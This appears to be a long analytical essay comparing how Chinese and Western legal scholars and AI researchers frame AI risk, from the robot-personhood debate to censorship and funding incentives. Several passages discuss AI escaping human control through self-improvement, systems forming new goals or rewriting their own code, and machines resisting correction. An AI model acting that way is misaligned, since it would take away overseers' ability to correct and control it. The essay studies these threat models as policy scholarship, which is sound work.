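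Some measures would serve both sides. Regulators would learn about both discrimination and dangerous abilities if they made companies report serious incidents and give outside testers access to their models. Other measures compete for money and legislative time. A compensation fund for novelists does nothing about pathogens, and limiting the training of very large models does little for someone defamed by a smaller one. Which should come first depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. The critics are right about priorities if the chance is one in a billion and surely wrong if it is one in a hundred, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

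### English-language law journals

Most English-speaking lawyers don't write about any of this. Caputo (2025) observes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that most legal scholarship since ChatGPT has treated AI as something that changes particular areas of law, such as copyright or free speech. A year earlier, Arbel and colleagues wrote that legal scholars had "offered little" to the debate about regulating AI as a technology and had left it to computer scientists and technologists. As examples of good existing work, they cited research on corporate liability for algorithms, copyright infringement and driverless cars that hit pedestrians. All three subjects would fit the Chinese template of legal harms and remedies.

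Legal scholars writing in American law reviews often claim that nobody has dealt properly with their subject, so one should discount these complaints a little. Arbel and colleagues name two exceptions, Kolt and Simon Chesterman, who teaches in Singapore. But Caputo, who was making a different argument, describes the same mainstream as Arbel and colleagues do.

Arbel and colleagues propose regulating AI itself, including research and development. In China, Ding Xiaodong argues nearly the opposite, that AI should be regulated in the setting where it is used, with an exception for major public safety. The disagreement does not seem to be between an American view and a Chinese one, because Arbel and colleagues say that even the broader American work has mostly concerned particular uses of AI. Ding's approach would therefore be fairly ordinary in an American law school.

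Kolt finds that the American and European proposals of the time did too little about general-purpose systems, the spread of AI tools to people who would misuse them, and damage to social and political institutions. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, try a varied set of measures that they can expand quickly, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. Chinese supporters of inclusive and prudent regulation would be fairly comfortable with the experiments, but they would find it harder to accept the extra weight on the worst outcomes, because it could justify strict limits before anyone has been hurt.

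Kolt also considers disasters that safety researchers don't usually have in mind, in which automated systems manipulate what people read, distort a society's values and destabilise its politics. Guo Jianan, who wants Chinese regulators to protect "content security", has very similar worries. Although Kolt wants to protect democratic institutions and Guo socialist values, both think large amounts of machine-written text could do serious damage without any single victim who could sue.

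*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction, but generally accept that it isn't zero. The paper criticizes existing rules for covering only separate risks such as consumer safety, cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. It bases the duty on the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law, combined with the right to life, which can require states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them.

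Two steps in this argument are doubtful. States and lawyers still dispute whether the precautionary principle binds everyone. And almost any new technology would meet a standard of probability above zero. The duty needs some threshold of plausibility, which brings back the dispute about probability that the principle was supposed to avoid. Liu Yonghong and Li Wenying invoke the same principle in China against poor data compliance and technological monopoly. Lawyers in both countries can use the principle, and they choose which risks to apply it to.

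The article is hard to classify by country because it appeared in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, but all three authors have taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

A newer group of lawyers works on alignment directly. Caputo argues that alignment resembles jurisprudence, the theory of how judges should decide cases. Both try to steer a powerful decision-maker through situations that nobody foresaw, and both do it with written language that someone will have to interpret. Kolt and colleagues, who have the opposite complaint to Arbel's, say that alignment researchers have generally overlooked law. They survey three ways to use it:

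- Developers could train systems to follow the content of the law, even where the law doesn't bind a machine. An AI sales agent would avoid statements that would be fraud if a person made them.
- They could adapt the methods courts use to interpret vague or incomplete rules, and apply them to the written principles that companies give their models.
- They could borrow legal structures for problems of trust and delegation, such as the law on what an agent owes the person who appointed it.

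Kolt and colleagues draw partly on *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, a *Villanova Law Review* article by their coauthor Boeglin (2026). They also point out that recent safety statutes in California and New York refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Aligning an AI system with the law requires deciding which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues consider the country where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. They base their case mainly on the legitimacy of law in democracies, so it gives a developer in Beijing rather little guidance. A legally aligned chatbot there would have to uphold core socialist values, because the Interim Measures require it. Chinese lawyers who want to write alignment into statute start from existing Chinese law.

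### Chinese computer scientists

The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three prominent Chinese scientists who have been discussing AI's risks for years. It also quotes the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, who said at a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about those risks in China.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain and improve itself repeatedly. He was mostly hopeful, though unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In a 2021 paper, he and six coauthors attributed the risks of general AI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Three years later, Arbel and colleagues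 called their article one of the first works of legal scholarship on alignment.

Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He later said that people should speed up work on defences instead of slowing AI down, which he compared to strengthening the shield rather than blunting the spear. This works only if defences can keep up with AI, and his own institute hasn't been a major producer of safety research.

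Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does much of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous abilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. This is fine as a slogan for funding more safety research, but it has a problem as a law because safety and capability have no common unit. A company could turn any rising straight line into a 45-degree one by stretching one axis. Zhou also has some official influence. He chairs a standards group on AI safety, and at its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

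Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University helped found the field of AI in China. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. He dismissed the risk of AI-made weapons at the time and considered deepfake fraud a bigger present risk. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

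The essay is quite critical of all three. Huang's 2021 paper, for example, uses "consciousness" in one place to mean an ability to learn that would make AI easier to understand, and elsewhere to mean a quality that lets it evade control. It proposes artificial evolution as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls it extremely difficult a paragraph later. It is also unclear how freely Chinese experts speak, since they generally avoid contradicting the Party in public. But most of these statements were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not mainly trying to reassure foreigners.

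Three vocal scientists can't show what the average Chinese computer scientist thinks. Others have also spoken out, including Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI and later warned at the World AI Conference that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Counts of published research give a broader picture. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory had coauthored about one paper in ten.

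The growth looks even faster over a longer period. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, and 6 a month over the seven months before that. It counted only papers with a substantial Chinese contribution that studied frontier models, meaning mainly large general models and AI for scientific research. The number of papers a month rose from 6 to 57, more than ninefold, in about three years. That comparison is rough because it sets an average against a single month and assumes that Concordia AI kept the same inclusion rules.

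"Frontier safety" also covers more than catastrophic risk. The 2024 collection includes work on watermarks and deepfake detection, which a Chinese lawyer would put under false information. It also includes tests from Tianjin University for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES tests cover both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony, so they measure alignment in two of its Chinese senses.

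### Four groups

The usual comparison is between Chinese legal scholars and Western safety researchers, who differ in both country and discipline. The table adds the two missing groups, Western legal scholars and Chinese technical researchers. In the row on law, "Chinese" means published in Chinese-language journals, but in the row on technical work it means written by researchers based in China, because Chinese computer scientists publish much of their research in English.

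| | Chinese | English-language or Western |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Mostly data, personal information, copyright and false information, with a separate concern for state security. One of the twelve abstracts names loss of control. Weng's detailed proposals for an AI Chernobyl appeared in a policy journal. | Mostly copyright, free speech, liability and particular uses of AI. A minority writes about catastrophe or alignment, including Kolt, Arbel and colleagues, Druzin and colleagues, and Caputo. |
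| Technical research | A growing specialist field works on alignment, misuse and dangerous abilities. Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo all warn about very capable systems. | A specialist field works on misalignment, failed oversight and catastrophe. Most AI researchers work on other things. |

Chinese and Western legal scholars resemble each other more than either group resembles the safety researchers in its own region. In both regions, legal scholars mostly start from harms that a court or regulator can already deal with, and the people who worry about controlling AI are mostly technical. Discipline therefore probably explains more of the usual contrast between Chinese legal scholarship and Western safety research than country does.

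Even "discipline" is too broad a category. Kolt reports that only about 2 percent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety, so Western safety researchers were a small minority in their own field. The usual contrast therefore compares mainstream Chinese legal scholarship with a specialist minority of Western AI research, and it can't show that Western researchers in general worry more about the risks those specialists study.

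Country still matters in at least one way. The Chinese writing on ideology, rumours and data sovereignty has no close equivalent in the American legal articles on catastrophe, even though American politicians worry about foreign platforms. The closest is Kolt, who is concerned with protecting democratic institutions.

It is harder to say whether Chinese lawyers neglect catastrophe more than American lawyers do. The American articles appeared in law reviews and Weng's in *China Soft Science*, which might mean that American law journals are more open to the subject. But anyone who searches for articles on extinction will find some, even if they are rare, so these examples don't show how common such articles are. Not all Chinese lawyers neglect the subject, either. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a senior Chinese legal scholar wants the authorities to have the power to pause AI that poses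 existential risks.

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) makes a stronger claim about differences between countries. It contrasts the American debate over whether advanced AI could threaten humanity with the views of Chinese policymakers, who largely see AI as powerful but governable. Its description of Chinese policymakers may well be right, but it compares a public debate with the views of officials, and many American officials would also call AI governable.

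The same newsletter issue contains a better example of a national difference. A major state-affiliated think tank in China accepted that general AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agreed that current systems couldn't do it. A Western safety researcher would typically take that as a reason to prepare while there is still time, whereas the think tank chose to deal with other things first. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how early to act, and some of Gebru's American readers would side with the think tank.

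### What counts of articles add

Three Chinese studies use software to compare Chinese and foreign research. Lai Xianjin (2022), of the Central Party School, maps research on AI and governance in *人工智能治理研究的发展态势与展望*. Zhang Tao and Wang Zheng (2024) review research on algorithm governance in *国内外算法治理研究的主题比较与发展趋势*. Li Youhuan and Shou Songtao (2024) cover research on the ethical risks of AI in *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展*. All three draw on CNKI for Chinese articles and on Web of Science, a commercial index, for foreign ones.

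| Study | Sample | Method | Stronger in Chinese work | Stronger in foreign or English work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 2,824 Chinese and 3,549 English articles, to 2021 | Keyword maps | Social, government and data governance | Models, management, optimisation |
| Zhang and Wang | 415 Chinese and 358 English articles | Topic model | Market supervision, recommendation algorithms | Personal data protection, algorithm technology |
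| Li and Shou | Articles from 2014 to 2024 | Keyword maps | Education ethics, ethical risk, ethical governance | Medical ethics, mental health, applications |

A keyword map shows which keywords authors use together and how often. Zhang and Wang's topic model uses titles, abstracts and keywords to find groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, and the researchers then name each group. They chose the number of groups using a statistical measure of how well the model predicts the words, and settled on nine topics in each language.

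None of Zhang and Wang's eighteen topics is about catastrophe or alignment. The foreign topics include law, social media, discrimination, interpretability, data security and platform work. The lack of a catastrophe topic is weak evidence that foreign scholars care no more about catastrophe than Chinese ones do, because Zhang and Wang searched for "algorithmic governance", "algorithmic regulation" and "algorithmic power". Safety researchers rarely use those phrases, so the search would have missed most of their work.

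The result is more useful for comparing scholars who do use such phrases. Personal data stands out in the foreign articles, probably because of the European Union's data protection law, although it is usually seen as a Chinese preoccupation. The Chinese articles stand out for market regulation, including price discrimination and collusion by algorithm. Market power came up only twice in the twelve abstracts on generative AI, so Chinese scholars seem to worry about different things when the subject changes from "algorithms" to "generative AI".

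The studies also fail to separate country from discipline, as does the usual contrast. Lai found that the English articles were mainly in science and engineering journals and the Chinese ones mainly in the humanities and social sciences. The prominence of "optimisation" in English and "social governance" in Chinese may therefore only reflect the difference in discipline. Zhang and Wang similarly say that most researchers on the subject in China are social scientists, while foreign research draws on a wider range of fields.

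An article's language is also a poor guide to its author's country. Authors in China contributed to 21 percent of the English articles in Lai's sample, second only to authors in the United States, with 26 percent. Zhang and Wang counted English articles by Chinese scholars as foreign. Lai suggests that some Chinese scholars now publish in English instead of Chinese, which would move their work from the Chinese sample to the other one. If these scholars are also the most interested in Western debates, both studies will overstate how much China differs from the West.

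Zhang and Wang kept 415 of the 590 Chinese articles that their search found (70 percent), but only 358 of the 2,592 English ones (14 percent), and removed the rest as irrelevant. Removing so many English articles may have been right, since the English search terms probably caught a lot of unrelated engineering, but it means that the researchers' own idea of the subject could have influenced the English sample much more than the Chinese one.

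Even with perfect samples, keywords would miss most of what makes up a framing. A keyword can identify a risk, but it usually doesn't show who causes it, who suffers or what the author wants done. It doesn't show the author's opinion either, since an article that calls superintelligence a fantasy has the same keyword as one that predicts it within ten years. Words such as 安全 (safety or security) and 失控 (loss of control) also change meaning between languages and authors. Lai points out that "governance" isn't among the twenty most frequent English keywords, and warns against treating it as equivalent to the Chinese 治理.

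Small groups of articles disappear too. Zhang and Wang sort 415 Chinese articles into nine topics, an average of about 46 each, so a theme that five scholars wrote about would almost certainly end up inside a larger topic. Lai's sample also ends in 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the writing that people now want to compare.

### A matched study

To separate country from discipline, researchers would have to sample all four groups in the same way. They could randomly select articles on generative AI published from December 2022 onwards in leading Chinese law journals and in comparable journals in the United States, Britain and Europe. Searching for "risk" in the title would repeat the bias in the sample of twelve abstracts. For technical work, they could take papers on large models from the same international conferences and sort them by where the authors work. They would need to sample from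 all such papers, not only those on safety, to avoid comparing general legal scholars with specialists in risk.

Two bilingual readers would then separately code the full text of each article. They would record the main harm, its cause, its victim and the proposed remedy, and whether the author treats catastrophe as a serious possibility, rejects it or only mentions it. Ideally the readers wouldn't know which country an article came from. This is hard to arrange for law articles because a reference to the Civil Code can reveal the country, but someone could first replace the names of statutes and courts with neutral labels.

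Length could also skew the comparison, because Arbel and colleagues' article is more than seventy pages long, while Xie covers the whole Chinese template in seven. An author with ten times the space has many more chances to mention extinction in passing, so the readers should record how much of an article concerns catastrophe as well as whether it mentions extinction.

The samples would have to be fairly large because legal articles rarely discuss catastrophe. If 3 percent of Chinese law articles and 10 percent of English ones took it seriously, researchers would need about 200 articles from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require about 800 articles, which is a lot of reading but reasonable for a funded project.

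Suppose the technical papers then came out at 25 percent for China and 30 percent for the West. The gap between disciplines would be at least 20 points in both China and the West, while the gap between China and the West would be at most 7 points, so discipline would explain most of the contrast. If English law articles came out at 28 percent instead of 10, with the other three figures unchanged, Western lawyers would be writing about catastrophe nearly as often as Western technical researchers. Only Chinese law journals would then rarely discuss it, and neither the habits of lawyers nor the views of Chinese scientists could explain why.

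## Why catastrophic framings are uncommon in Chinese law journals

Nobody has done such a study yet, so the claim that Chinese law journals rarely discuss catastrophe still rests mostly on a small sample of abstracts. If it is right, there are at least five possible reasons, and several could apply at once. Legal method may lead scholars to focus on smaller harms. An earlier debate about robots may have made catastrophe an embarrassing subject. Universities and journals may reward other work, political limits may discourage writing about catastrophe, and some scholars may think that talk of extinction mostly helps American companies. Each explanation also has other implications that researchers could check.

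### The habits of legal method

Catastrophic framings may be uncommon because legal work needs a victim, a defendant and a remedy, and a disaster that ended civilisation would leave none of them. If so, lawyers in other countries would be expected to avoid the subject too, and most English-speaking lawyers do avoid it.

The method can cover even dangers that are not clearly defined. Zhou Guangquan (2026), in *人工智能时代的过失犯论*, asks when the people behind an AI system are guilty of negligence. Zhou thinks it should be enough that they could foresee a low-level danger, even one that is hard to specify. In Zhou's view, requiring them to have foreseen the particular accident is too strict, and relying on a vague feeling of unease is too loose. Zhou would then require them to design a reasonable and systematic way to exclude the risk, using the technology of the time.

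If an AI agent running the pumps at a chemical plant released a poisonous gas, prosecutors following Zhou's approach wouldn't have to prove that the developer foresaw which valve the agent would open. They could argue that the developer should have expected dangerous mistakes and provided a manual shut-off. That is fairly close to a duty to prevent loss of control. But Zhou also assumes that AI can't be used without human involvement, so there is always a person to charge, and charging that person only helps if the legal system still functions after the disaster.

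Legal method can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese scholars in other fields seem to have had similar preferences. In *人工智能风险研究* (2020), Wang Yanyu, who works on the history of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained that Chinese scholars mostly confined AI risk to data, algorithms and information security, or to a single field. The work Wang reviewed covered ideology, networks and national security as well as crime, and many of the scholars who wrote it did not need to identify a defendant in their work.

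A bigger problem with this explanation is that only a few years ago, Chinese criminal lawyers using the same legal method wrote quite freely about machines destroying humanity.

### The robot debate of 2017–2019

In July 2017 the State Council published a plan for developing a new generation of AI, and criminal lawyers began writing about AI in large numbers. Many asked whether an intelligent machine could be a legal subject, with rights and duties of its own, or even a criminal subject, which a court could convict and punish.

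In January 2019, Liu Xianquan of the East China University of Political Science and Law gave one of the boldest answers, in an article that a Japanese law review later translated as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*. He rates a cash machine as 10 to 30 percent human because it can recognise a password, a system that uses deep learning as possibly 50 to 70 percent, and a future "strong" robot as more than 90 percent. He doesn't say how he measured these percentages. He thinks a court should be able to convict a strong robot because it would act on its own consciousness and will, outside its programming.

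Liu also proposes punishments for robots. If the robot had no body, a court could delete the data it needed for its crime, which Liu compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. The court could also rewrite the program to bring the robot back under human control, or erase it altogether as a death penalty. If the robot had a body, the authorities could confine it, teach it ethics and law, and destroy it if it could not be reformed. Some critics objected that no existing punishment fits a machine. Liu replies that China's 1979 Criminal Law had no punishments for organisations either, and legislators later created some.

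Liu bases the danger on a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI might end human civilisation. He argues for acting early because if lawyers prepare for strong robots that never arrive, they have merely worried too much, but if the robots arrive and nobody has prepared, it will be too late. This argument leaves out the downsides of preparing, and it would justify preparing for any disaster, however unlikely.

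Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控*, show that lawyers could discuss catastrophe without putting robots on trial. They describe threats at three levels:

- Humanity faces autonomous weapons, and machines that escape control once they exceed human intelligence.
- Society faces mass unemployment and the disruption of human relationships.
- Individuals face injury and the loss of their privacy.

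Zhang and Li want the law to keep treating AI as a tool. Companies could use most AI freely, but would need approval for systems with emotions or self-awareness, such as companions for lonely people. The law would ban autonomous weapons. Researchers could study brain-like technology that might overthrow humanity, but no one could use it outside research, much as the law allows some cloning research but forbids cloning people.

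This is an ordinary scheme of permits and bans, and the risk to humanity fits into it easily. The technical part of the article is much weaker. It uses a blog post about an "artificial brain connectome" as part of its evidence that machines may soon surpass people. Zhang and Li write that AI cannot be aware of itself as people are, but later that it can already have independent consciousness. Confining the most dangerous systems to research would do little good if one of them escaped from the laboratory.

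In their note to *人工智能的法律调整研究* (2019), a set of three articles in a law journal, the editors wrote that the legal treatment of AI might decide humanity's future, and worried that people might mistreat highly intelligent robots. But the first article covered a more familiar subject, the use of taxes, competition law and consumer protection to regulate the AI industry.

The strongest attack came later in 2019 from Liu Yanhong, who went on to write about the three security risks of ChatGPT. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, published in *Oriental Law*, she called much of the new work "anti-intellectual", meaning that it defied common sense. She objected that authors were calling anything automatic AI, and suggested that by this standard they should include people injured by tractors. These authors treated a fatal accident at a Volkswagen factory in 2015 as a killing by a robot, though the machine had only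 followed its program, and some even discussed thefts from cash machines.

Liu Yanhong dismissed robot personhood as a pseudo-problem. Scholars had made much of Sophia, a talking robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017 and once said that it wanted to destroy humans. She considered this a publicity stunt. She pointed out that repair shops delete data and replace programs every day, and that nobody regards this as punishment, since the machine feels nothing. She answered the argument for preparing just in case by asking whether lawyers should also write rules for aliens and Iron Man. This answers Liu Xianquan's wager well, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks strong AI is much more likely than aliens.

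Liu Yanhong's best argument is that laws for superintelligent robots are self-defeating, because a machine that is more intelligent than people and does as it likes has no reason to accept a legal system that people designed for it. This is a serious problem for Liu Xianquan's punishments, but much less so for Zhang and Li's bans, which would apply to developers before such a machine existed. Liu Yanhong herself says that technical rules for developers and users could achieve the punishments' purpose.

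Others agreed with much of this. Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, complained of "science-fiction criminal law" and wanted lawyers to examine what developers do, including how they handle data and design algorithms. Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？*, argued that AI could not be a criminal because it was capable only in single fields and had no consciousness or feelings. The point about single fields is now outdated, since one model can draft a contract, write software and prove a theorem. The philosopher Xu Yingjin, who takes alignment seriously, similarly complained in *阐释的偏差* that films give the public needless hopes and fears about AI.

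Both sides of the robot debate gave consciousness too much weight, because a system can pursue the wrong goal and resist correction without having feelings. Liu Xianquan's dangerous robot has a will of its own, so showing that machines can't have one seems to remove the danger. Wang saw in 2020 that the danger doesn't depend on feelings. He considered the machine that becomes conscious and decides to rule people more a philosophical idea than a scientific one, and worried instead about systems that could change their goals or form new ones. He listed seven ways this might happen, including systems that rewrite their own code and robots that learn from each other. This concern is much closer to Western safety research, and most of Liu Yanhong's arguments don't apply to it.

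Liu Renwen rejected robot defendants but thought the danger was real. In *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, he replied to Liu Yanhong that AI's criminal risks were a "true problem", citing fatal accidents with self-driving cars. He proposed using "security measures", which let the state deal with a dangerous person or object without blaming anyone. If there was evidence that an AI system had seriously harmed people and might do so again, a court could take technical advice and order whatever would remove the danger. He asked supporters of robot punishment whether people would really be strong enough to destroy a machine that could enslave them, but one could ask the same about his court order.

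This debate also took place outside China. Hu (2019) argued in *Robot Criminals*, published in an American law journal, that robots meeting certain conditions could be criminally liable, partly because there may be no human sufficiently at fault. She also thought charging the robot could help identify the people to blame.

Chinese lawyers did not entirely drop the subject after 2019, though we would expect them to have done so if embarrassment explains the present silence. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024) revived the argument for ChatGPT, which it classed as weak AI, but it suggested that such systems might have free will. Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, took a middle position, that an AI system could count as an actor in a crime without being responsible for it. For example, a swindler might use an agent to write false invoices, and the agent might go further and empty the victim's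 bank account. If the agent counts as an actor, a court can use the existing rules on accomplices who exceed the plan to decide how much the swindler is responsible for.

Liu Xianquan has moved towards the mainstream. His 2025 article *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* is about privacy, though it still discusses strong robots. None of these three later abstracts opens with human extinction. Scholars may have learned from the criticism to ask about autonomous machines in less dramatic terms, but that is a guess. Good evidence for it would be admissions by authors or editors that they avoided the subject for fear of ridicule.

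### What universities and journals reward

Young academics who need publications have a reason to choose subjects they can write about quickly. In *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, Sun Jianwei (2026), deputy editor of *Oriental Law*, attributes the familiar list of risks and responses in "digital law" (which includes AI, data and online platforms) partly to the pressure of academic assessment. He says an author can summarise what others have said and produce something that looks like an acceptable article.

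Journals contribute to the problem. Sun says their own rankings lead them to prefer fashionable subjects that will attract citations. Some also commission articles after a new law, a new technology or a well-known case. In 2024, *Oriental Law* invited contributions to an issue on the legal status, rights, liability and governance of humanoid robots from promising young scholars who had not yet written for the journal.

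Sun's figures show that the field has become large. He searched CNKI for articles in journals indexed in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, using 13 terms such as AI, algorithms, robots and personal information.

| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Articles on digital law | 787 | 1,935 |
| All law articles | 8,875 | 8,285 |
| Digital law as a share of the total | 8.9% | 23.4% |

The number of articles on all other legal subjects therefore fell from 8,088 to 6,350, or by about a fifth. One of Sun's search terms is "network", so some of the articles it matched probably have little to do with AI. Even so, Chinese law journals clearly have plenty of room for articles on new technology, so a shortage of space can't explain why so few of those articles discuss catastrophe.

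Sun says that many of the proposals are little more than slogans, that they often don't match the risks in the same article, and that practitioners can't apply them. Scholars mostly write for other scholars, who also judge the results. Authors apparently do well with proposals that look practical and are quick to write, whether or not anyone could carry them out.

Sun also says that some journals prefer grand narratives to careful work on small problems, again because of citations. The end of humanity is a grand narrative, so these incentives don't necessarily discourage papers about catastrophe. They favor fashionable topics, which in 2018 included robots with minds of their own. Liu Yanhong suspected at the time that the State Council's plan and the pursuit of citations had both helped create the boom.

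Sun shares much of her irritation. He complains of authors who go from identifying risks to daydreaming about them, and of some who get their idea of the technology from science fiction. But he doesn't want editors to reject everything speculative, because a claim that people doubt now may later prove true. He thinks journals should leave some room for exploratory work, so that debate can separate the real problems from the false ones.

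The evidence from grants is also mixed. Jia Jian (2021), who had funding from the Supreme People's Court, begins *被害者視角* with the television series *Westworld* and asks how criminal law could protect intelligent machines, a topic far from any immediately usable proposal.

| Author | Position | Source and subject of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Xianquan | Criminal law should prepare for robots that could devastate humanity | National Social Science Fund, for online crime; China Law Society, for crime in internet finance |
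| Liu Yanhong | Such fears are illusions | National Social Science Fund, for big data and the courts; other grants |
| Jia | Criminal law might protect intelligent machines | Supreme People's Court, for public acceptance of criminal judgments; Chongqing's education commission, for the criminal liability of AI |
| Wang | AI that forms its own goals is a major risk | An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for the social risks of technology |
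| Ding | The law should regulate AI by context | Science ministry, for a major project |

Public money funded both Liu Xianquan and his fiercest critic, as well as Weng's article on an AI Chernobyl. But Liu Xianquan's grants were for online crime and internet finance, so he may have been free to write about robots without anyone having decided to pay for it. Wang's grant and one of Jia's were closer to what they wrote about. Five authors are too few to show what funders usually prefer, but their grants do show that state funding didn't rule the subject out.

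Legislation gives scholars another reason to be practical. Sun Xiaoxia argues that public anxieties, including the fear that AI might one day dominate people, shouldn't drive China's planned AI law. Scholars who hope to influence a draft have to propose measures that a ministry could administer. Such measures are harder to devise for extinction than for training data, though a licence for dangerous models would qualify.

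Incentives therefore explain why so many of the articles are alike better than why they don't discuss catastrophic risk. If that subject became fashionable again, the same incentives would probably produce many articles about it. Whether officials decide which subjects become fashionable is a separate question.

### Political limits

Chinese academics work under censorship, which could include a ban on predicting disaster. If such a ban explained why catastrophic framings are uncommon in Chinese law journals, Chinese publishers would presumably also remove predictions of disaster from their reports on Western warnings.

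For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, May 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays. All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles found |
|---|---|---:|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping American dominance through a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb | 13 |
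| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

Chinese writers who covered Amodei's essay generally kept its catastrophic framing. The popular technology account AI Era repeated Amodei's warning that humanity was about to gain powers beyond imagination. About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essay's claims. Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and discussions of the essay on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew nearly 280,000.

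The sources often left out what the essays said about China. Only 43 percent mentioned its competition with the United States, although this is central to all four essays. The figure was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The financial news site Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* without the events involving China.

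AI Frontiers attributes these omissions mainly to individual editors and contributors rather than to state instructions, because the original essays are freely available and some Chinese sources did discuss the rivalry. The editors may have feared trouble, and they may also have been catering to readers who were probably more interested in the technology than in geopolitics. Either way, Chinese readers learned that AI might escape human control, but often not that the author considered their government part of the problem.

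This is good evidence against a general ban on writing about catastrophe, but it has limits. The researcher couldn't have counted any articles that censors had already deleted. A neutral article isn't necessarily sympathetic, although AI Frontiers describes the coverage as both. Most importantly, the study covers media, not academic journals. State-affiliated bodies published little of the coverage, apart from the news site The Paper and one think tank. A law journal at a public university may well be more cautious than a technology account on WeChat.

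Chinese legal scholars could evidently argue about extinction in print, at least in 2019. Liu Xianquan quoted Hawking on the end of civilisation in one established Chinese law journal, and *Oriental Law* published Liu Yanhong's reply that such fears were nonsense. There may be a narrower limit on whose military AI scholars can present as a threat. Liu Xianquan's examples of dangerous military AI are Google's work for the Pentagon and a South Korean research centre. Zhang and Li describe American robots that killed civilians, and Wang discusses American military research at length, but none of them examines a Chinese weapons programme.

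That could reflect the sources available to them, since American companies and their employees argue about military contracts in public, but it resembles the gap in the media coverage. A Chinese lawyer can apparently write that machines may destroy humanity, but would find it much harder to write that the Chinese army or the Party might help them do it. This would discourage writing about some of the scenarios that Western researchers take most seriously, such as an arms race in which both governments neglect safety. It would not rule out others, such as a company being unable to shut down its own model, which is not an obviously sensitive subject.

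### Whose interests a warning serves

The last explanation is that some Chinese scholars distrust the warnings because of where they come from. Dong (2025), of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives a careful version of this argument in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* The article appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers.

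Dong asks why AI, if it really threatens human survival, doesn't unite countries. Experts from many countries meet, agree that it could and sign declarations, but then their countries go back to competing. She answers that countries are also competing over how to define the risk. People can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon, and climate change has measurable indicators, but nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by machines or something no one has thought of. Governments and companies are therefore free to choose a definition that suits them.

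She says the United States emphasises existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance and supports its case for spreading power among more countries. Companies likewise recommend approaches they claim to be particularly good at, such as alignment for OpenAI and constitutional AI for Anthropic. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists also warn about the dangers their own professions study.

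According to Dong, this reverses the usual order of policymaking, in which people find a danger and then design rules for it. Instead, they begin with a story about risk or a system of rules and then look for a technical threat that would justify it. Whoever gets others to accept a definition as scientific consensus gains influence over markets, technology and even the international order.

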